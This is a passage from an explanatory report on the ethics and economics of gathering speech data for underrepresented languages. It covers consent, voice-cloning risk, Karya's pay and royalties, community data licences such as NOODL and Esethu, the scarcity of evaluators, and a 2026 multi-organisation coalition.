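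People who understand the first use of a recording may not expect later ones. In 2023, TIME visited villages in Karnataka where people were recording Kannada speech about tuberculosis for a health charity's advice app. Karya, the non-profit that hired them, also planned to sell the recordings to AI companies that wanted examples of Kannada, largely regardless of the subject. Consent to help patients does not necessarily cover other uses, such as helping an advertising company. A project can ask for separate consent to research, public services and commercial sale. It can also ask people again when a new use arises, but this requires keeping their contact details, which creates a privacy risk.

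Voice cloning is a particularly serious later use of recordings. Current software can imitate a person's voice from less than a minute of speech, far less than speakers in the Indian and Kenyan projects recorded on average. Deleting a speaker's name does not make the voice anonymous. A criminal could use a clone to phone the speaker's relatives and ask for money. The villagers TIME met had already lost money to phone scams. Privacy law may protect the speaker, but she would first have to find out about the clone. Someone who has never heard a synthetic voice will probably learn more about the risk from listening to one than from a warning on a form.

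Speakers can easily withdraw their recordings only before release. Creative Commons, which publishes the most common open licences, states that those licences are irrevocable. If a speaker changes her mind after release, the project can delete her recordings from its own site, but people who have already downloaded them may keep using them. Removing her contribution from a trained model is even harder, because training blends it with thousands of others. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her recordings, which an outside company has little reason to do.

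The researchers working on Kanien'kéha still controlled the recordings, so they could set aside the voices of people who had died. Other projects can keep this option for some months by delaying publication after recording. They also need to give each speaker a code so they can find all her clips if she withdraws.

### What Karya pays

Karya hires low-income people in India to record and check language data, and pays at least $5 an hour. TIME reported that Chandrika, a teacher, earned 2,570 rupees for about six hours of reading Kannada aloud, roughly her monthly teaching pay after bus fares. She would get a 50% bonus once her recordings passed the checks.

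TIME put this pay at nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Local farm work is a better comparison, because many of these workers would otherwise do it. A student in a neighbouring village earned 350 rupees for a day in the fields, or about 44 rupees an hour over eight hours. Chandrika earned about 430 rupees an hour, roughly ten times as much. In 2026, NDTV reported that the rate was still $5, or about 455 rupees. The Kenyan project pays $15 for each hour of approved audio, which takes longer than an hour to record, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

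The hourly rate is high, but most people get only a few hours of work. By July 2026, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid them $4.42 million. That is an average of about $22 each, or less than five hours' pay, though some may never have started work. In 2023 the average was about $27. Karya tells workers that the job is temporary, and in 2023 it capped each person's earnings at $1,500 so that others could have a turn.

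Karya also reports that its work raised annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Even if every worker had earned the full $22 in that year, it would be a 25.8% rise only for someone with an annual income of about $85. Karya also says that 72% of workers previously had no income of their own, and a percentage rise cannot be calculated for them. The 25.8% therefore probably describes a smaller, more active group.

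Paid work from home can reach people who are not reached by other jobs. Karya cites a randomised trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal, in which three times as many women took jobs when the work was flexible and home-based. But better-connected people hear about such work first. When Karya opened an early version of its app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now gives out access codes through local charities.

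### Royalties from resale

In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Karya's chief executive explains how he expects royalties to work. When a client pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If a second client buys the same data for $100, the workers receive the full $100. According to TIME, each worker's share depends on the hours they worked.

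It is unclear how often this happens. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion article by two academics in India, calls the royalty payments "thin" but gives no amounts. It argues that companies prefer to buy data outright because it is hard to track each worker's claim once a dataset has become part of a model. Karya's published totals are for wages and do not list royalties separately.

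Royalties also conflict with open release, since nobody needs to buy recordings that are free to download. The recordings Karya's workers made for the Indian district project are open, so those workers should expect their income to come from wages. Exclusive sales rule out royalties too. Chopra says a client may pay ten times as much for exclusive rights, although few buyers want them yet for Indian languages.

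Karya says its workers own their data, which Chopra qualifies with "in principle". They have a claim on the money from a sale, but Karya finds the buyers and makes the sales. The workers' position is much weaker than Te Hiku's when judged by who can refuse or stop a use of the data.

The model also depends on companies' demand for a language. Chopra says companies pay for work in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, while work in tribal languages relies on donations. In 2023, grants also paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff.

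### When volunteering is fair

*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on language technology for smaller languages. More than 67% said that at least once they had not received proper credit, such as payment or authorship. Some were offered company merchandise for months of work, and others were told that helping their language should be reward enough. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the percentage. The respondents were also mostly researchers, so the figure does not describe village volunteers. Farmers may be more likely to go without proper credit, because unlike researchers they usually do not know what to ask for.

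Unpaid work is easiest to justify when speakers choose the goal themselves and can use what they make, as with the Pashto speech collection, and much harder when a company with a budget gets the data. People with spare time are also more likely to volunteer, so a project may need to pay to include day labourers or mothers of young children.

Pay may improve the data too. Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who sits unpaid on Karya's oversight board, told TIME that Karya's data usually have an error rate below 1%, and she attributed this partly to the wages. Nobody has tested this by offering different pay rates for the same task.

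### What each licence permits

| Licence | Who may use the data | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | Yes | None |
| CC BY 4.0 | Anyone | Yes | Credit the source |
| Kaitiakitanga | People whom the guardian allows | The guardian decides | Limits on each tool and dataset |
| NOODL | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit | Yes | Give credit and share adaptations under the same licence |
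| Esethu | Anyone, for research and other non-commercial purposes | By separate agreement, with no fee for African companies | Give credit and share adaptations under the same licence; fees pay for new data |

Unlike the other licences, the Kaitiakitanga licence is one that Te Hiku Media applies to software as well as recordings. Te Hiku says that using Kaituhi, one of its tools, to build Māori datasets or language models violates the licence. Te Hiku does not claim the material that other organisations upload, which stays under their guardianship. It calls the licence a work in progress.

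Under NOODL, the benefit can be money, access to computers, training or a role in building the system. The dataset's provider specifies the benefit, and the user must deliver it before using the data. The drafters hope that communities will choose the benefit, but the licence does not require providers to ask them. Using the World Bank's list of high-income countries as the dividing line also produces odd results. A large Chinese AI company owes nothing because China is not on the list, while a small university in Portugal would have to provide a benefit.

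*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) explains the terms of Lelapa's licence. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. A foreign-owned company based in Nairobi could therefore avoid the fee. African companies still have to request access, because the wording is only that the owners "may permit" commercial use.

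### Open release or community control

Open release lets anyone start building at once. A student in Nairobi can download several CC BY collections, combine them and publish a speech recogniser without negotiating with anyone. Adding data under the NOODL or Esethu licence would make this harder. Each licence requires adaptations to carry that same licence, so the student might have no lawful way to publish a dataset that mixes NOODL and Esethu data. Outsiders can also use open data to check companies' claims, as *PazaBench* did by testing speech recognisers.

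Okorie and Omino, who led the work on NOODL, argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025) that equal licence terms are unfair when users have unequal means. A student and a multinational company may download the same file, but the company also has computers, engineers and other data. Tarkowski adds that the company can release a product first and leave no market for local developers.

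This account of how large firms could take most of the value is plausible, but neither work measures how much they have taken. Speakers can also gain from a large company's work, especially if it releases the model, as Meta did with the recogniser that the Puno Quechua team used.

Community control can also make more data available. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The researchers did not release them because they had no suitable African licence that would benefit the people who created the data. Without a restrictive licence, such a group would realistically release nothing. Omino says the communities she consulted want to share, but find that the current form of openness harms them.

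The main objection to these licences is that they are hard to enforce. A company can train a model in private, and a community would struggle to prove which recordings the company had used. In some countries, copyright law may allow the training without any licence. Tarkowski, who is sympathetic to NOODL, does not settle what a community could do if a company broke the terms. The Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned his report, also has an interest in the licence because Mozilla projects supported its development.

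Restrictions also slow down people the community wants to help, because staff must answer requests, which a standard open licence does not require. Te Hiku Media says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot answer every request, and it gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

There is little evidence so far of how the African licences work in practice. As of April 2026, DhoNam was the only dataset to use NOODL. Rajab and colleagues released one dataset under Esethu, with 10 hours of isiXhosa from eight people reading a government magazine. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser on it lowered the word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, in a test on 40 minutes of speech from two people. This shows that the recordings are useful, but the test did not measure whether the licence earns money.

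Rajab and colleagues do project that licence fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost of the dataset and grows by 20% every quarter. Over four quarters, this would bring in

$$3 \times 0.01 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3) \approx 0.16$$

or about 16% of the original cost. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for 1.6 more hours of speech, rather than 883. The projection can be right only if later recordings are vastly cheaper or sales grow much faster than the paper says. The paper reports no actual licence income.

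Communities can set different terms for different parts of their data. They could publish a test set under CC BY, so that any developer can measure how well a model performs, and keep most of the recordings under terms they control. Voices that relatives would recognise, sacred stories and health conversations need more protection than a list of crop names.

### Whether evaluators are scarcer than models

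To control its data, a community also needs people who can judge what others build with it. Marivate, who co-wrote the Esethu paper, argues that the number of models has outgrown the number of people qualified to test them. He calls this the "annotation scarcity paradox". An evaluator has to judge whether an answer is fluent, true, safe and suited to the culture, which takes more than being able to read the language. The problem grows quickly because a single model can add hundreds of languages at once, while each language needs its own evaluators.

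Marivate's evidence is indirect. He reviews selected papers, mostly about Africa, and does not count evaluators. He shows that far fewer African languages have a benchmark than have some form of speech recognition, but a lack of money could explain that gap as easily as a lack of people. Ousidhoum and colleagues' respondents had trouble finding native speakers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two large online marketplaces for small tasks, but that may only mean few speakers have joined those sites.

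Karya's experience suggests that workers are available for widely spoken languages. Chopra told TIME that millions of people would take Karya's jobs, but there wasn't enough work to give them. Karya's workers and subject experts now check answers from Anthropic's Claude in seven Indian languages. One worker, a chemistry student, described learning to research unfamiliar topics and compare sources. Such research may be enough for many questions, but a question about a pesticide dose needs an agronomist who also knows the language.

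Marivate's claim is therefore most convincing for small languages and specialist subjects. For many languages, the *CommonLID* team found only one volunteer. For Hindi or Telugu, the main shortage is of funding and training, which Marivate also wants to see improved.

He discusses ways to use evaluators' time better. One is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how much each question reveals about the models taking the test. In a common version, the information from a question is

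$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the chance that a given model answers correctly and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For the same *a*, a question that a model gets right half the time gives about five times as much information as one that it gets right 95% of the time. Speakers could therefore spend their time on the first kind. But somebody must judge a fairly large set of answers before anyone can estimate *P* and *a*, and the smallest languages have no such set.

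### The September 2026 commitment

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations adopted a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Karya, Lelapa AI, Sunbird and the African research network Masakhane. Neither Meta nor Te Hiku Media was on the first list of signatories.

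The signatories of the Gates Foundation's joint text, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promise shared data under open licences and practices that protect consent and data sovereignty. They call for making non-proprietary data "open to every builder" and for returning value to communities through local ownership. These aims conflict if a community wants to charge foreign companies, as Lelapa does, or refuse some users, as Te Hiku does, but not if it freely chooses an open licence. The signatories do not say whether data on such restricted terms would count as open. Funders could decide this in practice by paying only for data under CC0, which Okorie says many already require in Africa.

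The signatories had not yet decided who would make such choices, and planned to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the following year. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that a secretariat will track each member's promises, and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps. Nudging partners would not let a village stop a company from using its recordings; for that, the coalition would need to give communities a vote on the terms or a contract they can enforce.

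The coalition's goal is measured in number of people, so work on a language with 50 million speakers counts a thousand times as much toward it as work on one with 50,000. The signatories could come close to 3.4 billion people and still leave out most of the world's small rural languages.
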